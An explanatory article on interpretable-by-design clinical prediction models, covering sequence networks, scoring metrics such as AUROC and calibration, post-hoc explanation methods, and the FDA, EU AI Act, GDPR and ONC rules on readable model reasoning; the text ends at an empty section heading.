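# Interpretable-by-design clinical prediction: prototype networks and recurrent decision trees compared with black-box sequence models

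## Patient histories, sequence models and how predictions are scored

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's hospital records to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as the patient dying in intensive care or the doctor changing the drug at the next visit. Some of these models fit on a printed card. Others, especially neural networks that read a whole history visit by visit, contain so many numbers that nobody can follow them from input to answer, even with full access to the program. Researchers call such a network a black box. A model is interpretable by design if its builders structured the calculation, or a stated part of it, so that a person can read it. Two such designs for patient histories are the prototype sequence network, which compares a new patient with a few stored cases, and the recurrent decision tree, which sends each visit through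 a series of branching questions and carries a memory forward to the next visit.

### A history as a model receives it

A hypothetical patient has rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. At each of four visits, the clinic records a disease activity score (higher is worse), C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation) and ALT (a liver enzyme that should stay below about 40). The doctor then decides whether to prescribe methotrexate, a standard arthritis drug that can irritate the liver.

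| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease activity score | 24 | 15 | 9 | 17 |
| C-reactive protein (mg/L) | 18 | 9 | 5 | 12 |
| ALT (units/L) | 22 | 31 | 95 | 27 |
| Methotrexate prescribed | yes | yes | no | ? |

The earlier columns weaken the case for methotrexate at visit 4, because the patient's liver enzyme tripled on the drug and fell back after the doctor stopped it. Visit 4 alone makes methotrexate look like a clear choice, since the joints are bad and the liver is fine.

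In *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) write $X_t$ for the measurements at visit $t$ and $A_t$ for the action the clinician then takes. The history $H_t$ is everything available when the clinician chooses $A_t$, $(X_1, A_1, \ldots, X_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, X_t)$. For the patient above, $H_4$ contains four sets of measurements and three past prescriptions.

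$H_t$ gets longer with every visit, but an ordinary formula expects a fixed number of inputs. One solution is a hand-built history summary, in which a person chooses the inputs that matter, such as the last treatment and the highest ALT so far. That would work well here because recording the highest ALT as 95 preserves the warning, but someone has to think of including it. A sequence model has to learn its own summary from the data.

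### How a recurrent network builds its memory

The recurrent neural network, or RNN, keeps a list of numbers that it updates at every visit. This list is its memory vector, $h$. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, give the whole calculation of a simple RNN in two equations:

$$h^{(t)} = \sigma\left(W^{hx}x^{(t)} + W^{hh}h^{(t-1)} + b_h\right)$$

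$$\hat{y}^{(t)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W^{yh}h^{(t)} + b_y\right)$$

The first line updates the memory. The network multiplies the new visit's data $x^{(t)}$ by one table of weights and the old memory $h^{(t-1)}$ by another, adds the two results and a constant, and squeezes each number into a narrow range with the function $\sigma$. The second line turns the memory into a prediction $\hat{y}^{(t)}$. The softmax function makes the outputs positive and scales them to sum to one, like probabilities. The network uses the same weights at every visit. Training sets them by repeatedly adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error on past patients.

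For example, suppose the memory is a single number. The input is 1 when ALT is above 40 and 0 otherwise, the input weight is 2, the memory weight is 1, and the squeezing function is tanh, which keeps values between −1 and 1. The memory starts at 0 and stays at 0 through visits 1 and 2. At visit 3, ALT is above 40 and the memory rises to tanh(2) = 0.96. At visit 4, ALT is normal again, but the memory is still tanh(0.96) = 0.75. With a negative output weight, it would lower the predicted probability of methotrexate.

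If the memory weight is halved to 0.5, the trace of the liver episode drops to 0.45 at visit 4, then 0.22, then 0.11. During training, the error signal also shrinks as it passes back through the steps, which makes it harder for the network to learn from distant visits. Lipton and colleagues explain that the influence of an early input either shrinks or grows exponentially as the gap between that input and the output widens.

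The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, is the usual remedy. It adds a separate store beside the ordinary memory, controlled by learned gates. The input gate sets how much new information enters the store, the forget gate (added in 2000) sets how much of the old content remains, and the output gate sets how much the rest of the network receives. With the forget gate near 1 and the input gate near 0, the liver warning could stay in the store almost unchanged for twenty visits.

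Transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, do not keep a running memory. For each position in the history, a transformer calculates how much weight to give each of the others, and it repeats this over many layers. It can therefore use information from earlier visits directly, without passing it through a long chain of updates, but long histories require more computation. Researchers have trained such models on health records for some years; *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) cites Med-BERT, from 2021, among its forerunners.

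In any type of network, the encoder is the part that condenses a history into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the embedding. For example, *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming and Qu, 2019) uses an RNN's memory vector after the last step as the embedding.

### Why nobody can read the memory

It is hard to say what any one number in a recurrent network's memory vector represents, even though anyone with the program can print the vector. In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained on text and described two causes. One is size, since the networks have hundreds or thousands of memory units and millions of weights. The harder problem is that each input word changes almost every unit and each unit responds to many different words, so no single number stores a given fact.

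Those experiments used words rather than blood tests, but the update equation suggests that the memory numbers should be no easier to interpret when a network reads patient records. The table $W^{hx}$ can mix every measurement into every memory number, and $W^{hh}$ mixes the memory numbers with one another at each visit. Training rewards only correct predictions, so nothing pushes the network to store information about the liver in one memory number and the joints in another. (The one-number memory above was legible because a person chose its weights to make it so.) There are exceptions. Ming and colleagues cite earlier work that found some single units tracking something recognisable, such as whether a passage is inside quotation marks, and others with no discernible meaning.

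Newer and larger clinical models have the same property. Some of these are foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. *Glyph* (2026) reports that single dimensions of their embeddings typically mix unrelated clinical concepts. Its partial remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each embedding using a dictionary with many more directions than the embedding has dimensions. Only a few directions are active for any one patient. The dictionary's directions are easier to label than the original dimensions, but the autoencoder doesn't change the underlying model.

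### Three things people call interpretable

Some people call the result of a method like that one interpretable, and others use the same word for a six-line score card. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers claimed interpretability without defining it, and his distinctions are still in use. Three cases matter for clinical models.

In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person given the model and a patient's data could work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time and reach the same answer. Lipton calls this simulatability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies the same test a decade later, and limits the depth of its standard decision trees so that they pass.

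Under a looser standard, a reader only has to be able to follow each individual prediction. A decision tree can meet this standard and still be hard to understand as a whole, because the number of branches can grow much faster than the length of any one path. Matsson and colleagues found that a near-optimal tree for predicting changes of arthritis drug needed around 30 leaves (end points), which they thought was hard to take in all at once. The path for one patient was still fairly short. In an evenly balanced tree of 32 leaves, each path has five questions. Being able to follow one path may be enough for a doctor checking a single recommendation, but not for a committee that wants to know what the model does in general.

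To follow a path, a reader must also understand the questions along it. "Is diastolic blood pressure over 150?" is understandable in a way that "Is history number 7 above 0.3?" is not, however short the path is. Lipton calls this requirement decomposability, meaning that each input, parameter and calculation should have its own intuitive explanation.

Finally, a separate method can give a black-box model's prediction a post-hoc explanation, for instance by highlighting the visits that seem to have influenced the prediction most. The model itself remains opaque, and Ming and Qu point out that the explanation can be incomplete or inaccurate.

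The type of model does not determine which case applies. Lipton argues that a deep enough decision tree or a linear formula with enough terms can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Predicting the doctor and predicting the patient

From the arthritis patient's history at visit 4, a model could predict whether the doctor will prescribe methotrexate today or whether the disease will be under control in six months. Papers report both kinds of prediction with the same scores, and the two are easy to confuse.

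A model that predicts a clinician's next action describes a treatment policy, the pattern that links what clinicians know to what they do. Matsson and colleagues predict, among other things, whether a clinician will order an MRI scan for a patient with suspected Alzheimer's disease. Such a model can help describe current practice, reduce needless variation in it, or estimate from old records how well a different policy would have worked. A high score means that the model imitates clinicians well, but it is not evidence that their decisions were right, because a perfect imitation would include their mistakes.

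An outcome model predicts what will happen to a patient's health. For example, *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data* predicts death in intensive care. These outcomes are what patients care about, but they depend partly on the treatment each patient later received.

Two datasets recur in this research. MIMIC is a series of public databases of anonymised hospital records from Boston. The current version, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 364,627 patients and 94,458 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2022. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, or ADNI, has followed older people with normal memory, mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease since 2004, now at over 60 sites in the United States and Canada. MIMIC records routine care, whereas ADNI is a research study whose protocol, in one phase, scheduled MRI scans for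 new participants at entry and after 3, 6 and 12 months. Doctors therefore did not freely choose every scan in ADNI, which makes the data hard to use for testing whether a model has learned how doctors decide.

### Scoring a prediction

The most common score in this field is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the fraction of all possible pairs of patients, one who had the event and one who did not, in which the model gave the higher probability to the patient who had it.

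Suppose a model estimates the risk of death for five patients:

| Patient | Predicted risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | died |
| B | 0.60 | survived |
| C | 0.40 | survived |
| D | 0.30 | died |
| E | 0.10 | survived |

Pairing each of the two patients who died with each of the three survivors gives six pairs. Patient A, who died, ranks above all three survivors, so those three pairs are correct. Patient D, who also died, ranks above E but below B and C, so one pair is correct and two are wrong. The AUROC is therefore 4/6, or 0.67. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Some papers report the AUROC as a percentage. When there are more than two possible treatments, researchers usually score them against one another in turn and average the results.

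The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) emphasizes performance on the patients a model flags. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the event, and recall is the share of all events that the model flags. A standard approximation to the AUPRC is the average of the precision at each death, counting down from the top of the list. Here the precision is 1/1 at A and 2/4 at D, which gives 0.75. If B and C had died instead of A and D, the AUROC would still be 4/6, but the AUPRC would fall to 0.58 because the top-ranked patient would be a false alarm. The AUPRC also depends on how common the event is. Random guessing scores about 0.4 when 40% of patients die and about 0.01 when 1% do, so values from different hospitals are hard to compare.

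In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that the rarity of an event is not a good reason to prefer the AUPRC to the AUROC. Many researchers prefer it for that reason, and a 2026 review of lung complications around surgery, *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, recommends adding it on the same grounds. Swapping two adjacent patients who are in the wrong order raises the AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the AUPRC more near the top. The AUPRC therefore suits a clinic with few treatment slots, but it can also favour whichever group of patients has more events. In a simulation with event rates of 5% in one group and 1% in the other, choosing models by AUPRC improved the ranking mainly within the 5% group, and in the more realistic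 version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. On real data, this tendency appeared where the groups' event rates differed widely, but results were mixed where the rates were close.

Calibration measures how well predicted risks match how often the event occurs. Among patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk, about 20% should have the event. The most basic check compares the average predicted risk with the proportion of patients who had the event. The five predictions above average 0.44, and 2 of the 5 patients (0.40) died. With a realistic number of patients, researchers plot observed frequency against predicted risk across the whole range of predictions.

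The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. For the five patients it is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.01)/5 = 0.21. Predicting the average risk of 0.40 for every patient would score 0.24, so this model is only slightly better than that.

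### What a good AUROC can hide

If all five predictions are divided by 100, patient A's risk of death becomes 0.8%, and any doctor who believed it would send the patient home. The patients are still ranked in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.67, but the Brier score worsens to 0.40. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point with a model for ovarian tumours and also show that it underestimated risk in real data, though less severely. Among 894 women, the model reached a very good AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied.

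An average AUROC can also hide poor predictions for small groups, because they contribute few pairs to the total. Matsson and colleagues tried predicting the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from only the previous treatment. The average AUROC looked respectable, since doctors often continue the same treatment. But when they broke the results down by patient group, this method worked least well for people whose condition was changing fast, for whom a doctor would most want help.

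The AUROC also doesn't show how many alarms a ward will get. A model might, at its chosen threshold, catch 80% of the patients who will deteriorate and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. In a ward where 200 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, staff would receive 160 true alarms and 80 false ones. In a ward where only 10 of every 1,000 do, they would receive 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, yet the AUROC can be the same in both. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues want papers to report a measure that weighs the benefit of true alarms against the harm of false ones, along with the AUROC and a calibration plot.

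A model that does well on both ranking and calibration can still harm patients once doctors act on its predictions, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed for models that predict outcomes. If a model predicts a poor outcome for some type of patient, doctors may withhold a treatment that would have worked. Those patients then do badly, which makes the model look accurate.

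## Why clinicians and regulators ask for reasoning they can read

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network ranked the patients best, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient characteristics. Another model, a list of if-then rules, included the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

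Doctors regard asthma as a serious complication of pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that decided whom to send home using the learned rule that asthma lowers the risk of death would have withheld intensive care from patients who needed it.

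The neural network had learned from the same records and had probably picked up the same pattern, but nobody could read it to check. The researchers judged it too risky to use on patients and preferred logistic regression. They could have corrected the known problem with asthma, but they worried more that the network might contain other dangerous patterns that no rule had revealed.

### Why the test score missed the error

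A test score measures how well a model's predictions match the outcomes of patients who were not in its training data. In the pneumonia data, those patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so asthma was associated with a low death rate in both groups.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 patients. Of the 1,000 with asthma, 50 die (5%), and of the 9,000 without it, 990 die (11%). A model that uses only asthma status and ranks patients with asthma as lower risk gets an AUROC of 0.53. If a lung specialist reverses the ranking, the AUROC drops to 0.47, which is worse than chance, so the dangerous rule gets the better score. Its calibration would also look perfect, because 5% of the patients with asthma did die.

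The model correctly predicted what happens to patients with asthma under the usual treatment. The hospital needed to know what would happen if it sent these patients home, but the records held few such cases.

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible model that people can still read, using 14,199 pneumonia patients. It gives each variable its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves:

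$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The curve $f_j$ for age, for example, shows how many points each age adds to the score. The second sum covers a limited number of pairs of variables whose effects depend on each other. A standard formula then turns the total into a probability. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with a similar one for patients with a history of chest pain. Because asthma has its own term, a doctor can find that term and delete or redraw it. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would be less safe, since correlated variables could reproduce the same pattern.

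The readable model learned the error as easily as a black box would. It helped only because someone with medical knowledge read the asthma term and found it implausible.

### What clinicians say they want

Many clinicians who ask for explanations mean something other than the model's calculation. Diprose, Buist and colleagues (2020), in *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator*, sent 1,315 physicians a diagnostic problem with three versions of a risk calculator's output, one without an explanation and two with post-hoc explanations. Of the 170 who completed the survey, 88% preferred an output with an explanation. The two types of explanation did not differ in how much they changed what physicians said they would do. The response rate was 13% and the calculator was fictional, so the 88% may overstate how much physicians in general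 value explanations.

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine. The clinicians wanted to know which of a patient's features had driven a prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement. They also wanted to be able to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. They could accept a model that was sometimes wrong if they knew when it was likely to be wrong.

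Clinicians who already use a tool may ask for less explanation of how it works. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 clinicians who worked with a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis. They had come to trust it without a deep understanding of how it worked, through experience, expert endorsement and evidence that it had been right. This finding fits poorly with the claim in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) that physicians are unlikely to rely on models that cannot justify their outputs.

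In February 2025 the American Medical Association published a survey of nearly 1,200 physicians about AI tools of all kinds. Their most common requirements included a channel for reporting problems (88%), assurances about data privacy (87%) and integration with the electronic health record (84%). A hospital could meet all three with a black-box model. Almost half of the physicians (47%) ranked stronger oversight as the regulatory step that would most increase their trust.

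### What the rules require

Most of the main American and European regulations concern documents about the model or the people supervising it. Researchers sometimes overstate what the law requires. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, says that regulations require a justification for each automated clinical decision, but the main rules are narrower than that.

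| Rule | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance on decision-support software | Some readable reasoning, as a condition for avoiding regulation as a medical device | Current, but not binding |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Documentation and human oversight | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation to the affected person, for a short list of uses | General date of August 2026, with little practical effect yet |
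| EU data protection law, Articles 15 and 22 | An explanation to the affected person, for decisions made solely by automated means | In force |
| US certification of health record software | Documentation | Ends by 1 January 2027 |

### The American test for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include programs that recommend a diagnosis or treatment. Since 2016, a statute has exempted programs that meet four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. This guidance, dated 29 January, replaced a version issued three weeks earlier.

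To be exempt, a program must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's decision without dictating it. Fourth, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

For this last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended use and the patients it covers, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The program should also give information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data. The FDA adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the program applied its logic to that patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a treatment guideline.

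In one of the guidance's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, its labelling states the purpose, users and patients, and the doctor has plenty of time. The program still fails because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, gives too little detail on the independence and make-up of the development and validation data, and does not show which key variables influenced the recommendation. Of the requirements covered here, the one to show key variables comes closest to requiring readable reasoning.

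Even so, the guidance lists machine learning among the approaches a developer may summarise, so it does not automatically exclude black-box models. It also does not address whether a post-hoc list of key variables would be enough, or how closely such a list must match what the model did.

The FDA considers a professional facing a critical, urgent decision unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software for such decisions fails the fourth criterion however well it explains itself. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. Similarly, under the guidance the agency would regulate a program that predicts a heart event in the next 24 hours, but not one that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease. The agency also takes the level of automation into account. It is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion.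 This can lead them to follow bad advice, or to miss something because the system didn't flag it, and the risk grows when they are in a hurry.

For models that read patient histories, the type of data matters as much as the design. The guidance treats repeated measurements from a monitoring device as a pattern, and software that analyses patterns fails the first criterion. A recurrent decision tree that reads hourly pulse and oxygen levels would therefore be a medical device, however easy the tree was to read. Routine measurements from separate clinic visits generally do not count as a pattern, so a readable tool that listed treatment options for the arthritis patient in the earlier example might be exempt. The boundary is not sharp. One example accepts daily blood chemistry results, but another treats a series of heart-damage tests over 24 hours as a pattern.

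A program that fails the test can still be sold, but its developer must meet the requirements for medical devices, which can include FDA clearance or approval before sale. The fourth criterion therefore gives developers a reason to make software readable if it supports non-urgent decisions, but not if it raises intensive care alarms.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's summary, *AI Act*, one reason for the law is that often nobody can find out why a system made a prediction, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect. Medical software can be high-risk in two ways. The first, through product law (Annex I), applies to AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one and must be assessed by an outside body. The second, a list of sensitive uses (Annex III), includes emergency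 patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The deployer is the hospital or clinic. Developers must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that some lawful systems will have no such ability. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, and they must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Neither article requires a model whose calculation a person can follow, although such a model would make both easier to satisfy.

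Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that deployers base on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, so it would cover a patient whom a triage system ranked too low in an emergency department. A patient whose doctor used a model to choose an arthritis drug would normally have no claim, because such a model is high-risk, if at all, as a medical device rather than under Annex III.

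In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. By October 2026 only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

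Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, and the recital explaining the delay does not mention it, so it appears to apply from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. Its practical effect is doubtful for now, because the article that classifies systems as high-risk is postponed.

Two other provisions could weaken the duties for medical models. A system on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15, which include the transparency and oversight articles, apply to products whose own safety law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

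The EU is revising its medical device law. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on a reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, but that position is not yet law. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing bodies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The association has a financial interest in the outcome because its members sell independent testing.

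### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the Omnibus leaves it in force alongside the AI Act. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are some exceptions, which are narrower for health data. When people are subject to such a decision, Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

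For years lawyers disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in a recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the point in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

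That last suggestion matters for black boxes because a developer can test the effect of changing an input without being able to read the model. The judgment therefore requires an intelligible account of a decision, which a post-hoc method might provide if it accurately describes how the decision was made.

In most clinics, the word "solely" limits the right more than any of this, because a decision is not solely automated if a doctor considers a model's prediction before deciding. The court narrowed this exclusion in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital whose staff almost always follow a risk score, but the case concerned loans, and its application to medicine is uncertain.

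### American labels for predictive tools

The United States also has a voluntary certification programme for electronic health record software, and hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them, and they include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, training data, known risks and performance. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users must also be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software.

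Officials call this information a model card. In a February letter, the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label. The comparison is fair, because a food label lists the contents without giving the recipe, and a developer could similarly complete all 31 items for a neural network whose reasoning nobody can read.

The requirement is about to end. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that on 26 October 2026 the responsible agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), finalised a rule that removes the model cards. The agency had proposed to drop 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The final rule drops only 14, but it still removes the model cards. According to the law firm Reed Smith's analysis of the proposal, the agency's reasons were that the cards had no demonstrated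 clinical utility and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and some parts follow on 1 January 2027. The labels remain formally required for a few more weeks. After that, hospitals that want the information will have to ask vendors for it in their contracts.

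### Can a post-hoc explanation meet the demand?

A developer whose black box fails the FDA's test could add a separate program that lists the key variables for each patient. Two widely used methods for this are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Both present a prediction as a baseline plus a contribution from each input. LIME makes altered versions of the patient's record, runs the black box on them, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily.

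SHAP borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payout among players. The inputs join the calculation one at a time, and the contribution of input $i$ is the change in the prediction when $i$ joins, averaged over every possible order of joining:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{r}\left[f(B_r \cup \{i\}) - f(B_r)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $B_r$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in order $r$, and $f(B_r)$ is the prediction when the model has only those inputs. Suppose a black box predicts a 10% risk of death with no information, 30% from a high blood lactate alone, 15% from old age alone and 50% from both. Lactate adds 20 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes after age, so its contribution is the average, 27.5 points. Age adds 5 or 20, so its contribution is 12.5. The two contributions add up to the 40 points between the baseline and the prediction, but they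 don't show that lactate matters much more in an older patient. With 30 inputs there are over a billion combinations, so the program uses only a sample of them.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argued against relying on explanations of black-box models. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would be equivalent to it, and the hospital could use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore misrepresent the black box for some patients. If it agrees with the black box for 90% of patients, the doctor cannot tell which patients make up the other 10%. Even when the predictions agree, the explanation may use variables that the black box ignored. Rudin argued that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She separately claimed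 that such a model often exists.

This argument applies most directly to simple models that imitate a black box across many patients. SHAP's contributions, when calculated in full, add up exactly to the prediction for the individual patient. However, they describe what happens when inputs are removed rather than how the model combined them. They can still help find errors. If the pneumonia researchers had been able to run SHAP on their neural network, it would probably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk in many patients, but it could not have shown that they had found every such pattern.

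### Attention as an explanation

Attention looks like a way around the problem, because its weights are part of the model's own calculation. In 2016 Choi, Bahadori and colleagues introduced RETAIN, a network for health records designed to exploit this. Two recurrent networks read the patient's visits from the latest to the earliest. One gives each visit $i$ a single weight $\alpha_i$, and the other gives it a list of weights $\beta_i$, one for each number in the visit's embedding $v_i$. RETAIN then adds up the weighted visits:

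$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \beta_i \odot v_i$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists number by number. The model computes a score as a weighted sum of the numbers in $c$, then converts it to a probability. Since $v_i$ is a weighted sum of the diagnoses, drugs and procedures at that visit, the score splits exactly into a contribution from each of them. A doctor can see, for example, how much a heart drug two visits ago added to the score. But the weights come from ordinary recurrent networks, so the doctor cannot see why that visit received a high weight.

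Many other models lack even the exact split, because later layers mix the information again after the attention step. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested attention in text models, including some that read hospital notes. The attention weights often did not match other measures of importance, and quite different weights could give almost the same prediction. Other researchers replied that an explanation can be plausible and useful without being the only possible one.

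Fan and colleagues compared six explanation methods on hospital data from MIMIC-IV. They trained three sequence models to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each of the nine combinations of model and task, they explained about 1,000 samples and measured faithfulness by removing inputs. If an explanation is faithful, the prediction should drop sharply when the inputs it marks as important are removed, and should hardly change when the others are. Suppose removing the important inputs lowers a predicted risk from 0.60 to 0.20, while removing the others lowers it to 0.55. The drops are 0.40 and 0.05, and the combined score is 0.40 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.38.

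The best method combined attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the prediction would change if each weight changed slightly. It works only in models with attention, where it beat each of the other methods in at least four of six comparisons. The second-best method, Integrated Gradients, gradually changes the inputs from a neutral baseline to the patient's actual values and adds up the effects on the prediction. It also works in models without attention, but took about 15 times as long.

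Popular methods sometimes did worse than choosing inputs at random. LIME and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline back through the network's layers, each did so in three of nine combinations, and GIM, a method designed for language models, did so in two. SHAP always did better than random choice, but using it to explain all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would have taken an estimated 300 hours. These results support Rudin's distrust of some methods more strongly than they support her rejection of all of them.

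It also makes attention look more promising than the 2019 results did, though Fan and colleagues' useful results did not come from the raw weights. Adding an attention layer to one recurrent model lowered its AUROC for predicting death only slightly, from 0.958 to 0.944, and slightly raised its AUPRC. However, the tests remove inputs, which can produce records unlike any real patient's. Even when an explanation passes, a doctor may learn little from it about how the inputs worked together.

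### The case for judging models by results

Some critics think the demand for readable reasoning is a mistake. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of its mechanism. Careful observation and trials showed that both drugs helped patients. London argued that medicine's causal theories are often incomplete or wrong, so insisting on an explanation can mean choosing a plausible story over a reliable result.

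Reasoning that is readable and plausible can still lead to harmful treatment. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the extra beats. In a later large trial, published in full in 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

McCoy, Brenna and colleagues (2022), in *Believing in black boxes*, connect this history to evidence-based medicine, which ranks trial results above reasoning from mechanisms. They add that clinicians' own judgement is often hard to explain, but nobody bans it for that reason. In their view, an explanation has value only if it leads to something else, such as better performance or justified trust. If a black box saves more lives than the readable alternative, choosing the readable one means more patients die.

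Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a different objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. Many explanations of image models are heat maps that highlight part of an X-ray. The map shows which area influenced the model's output but not which feature of that area mattered, so the doctor has to guess, and is likely to assume it was the feature a doctor would have used. The explanation can then create unwarranted confidence in the model. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that such methods can help developers find faults, but they recommend thorough validation in several settings for reassurance about individual patients. They mainly criticise post-hoc explanation, as Rudin does, but she draws the opposite conclusion about what to use instead.

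### Where the drug comparison breaks down

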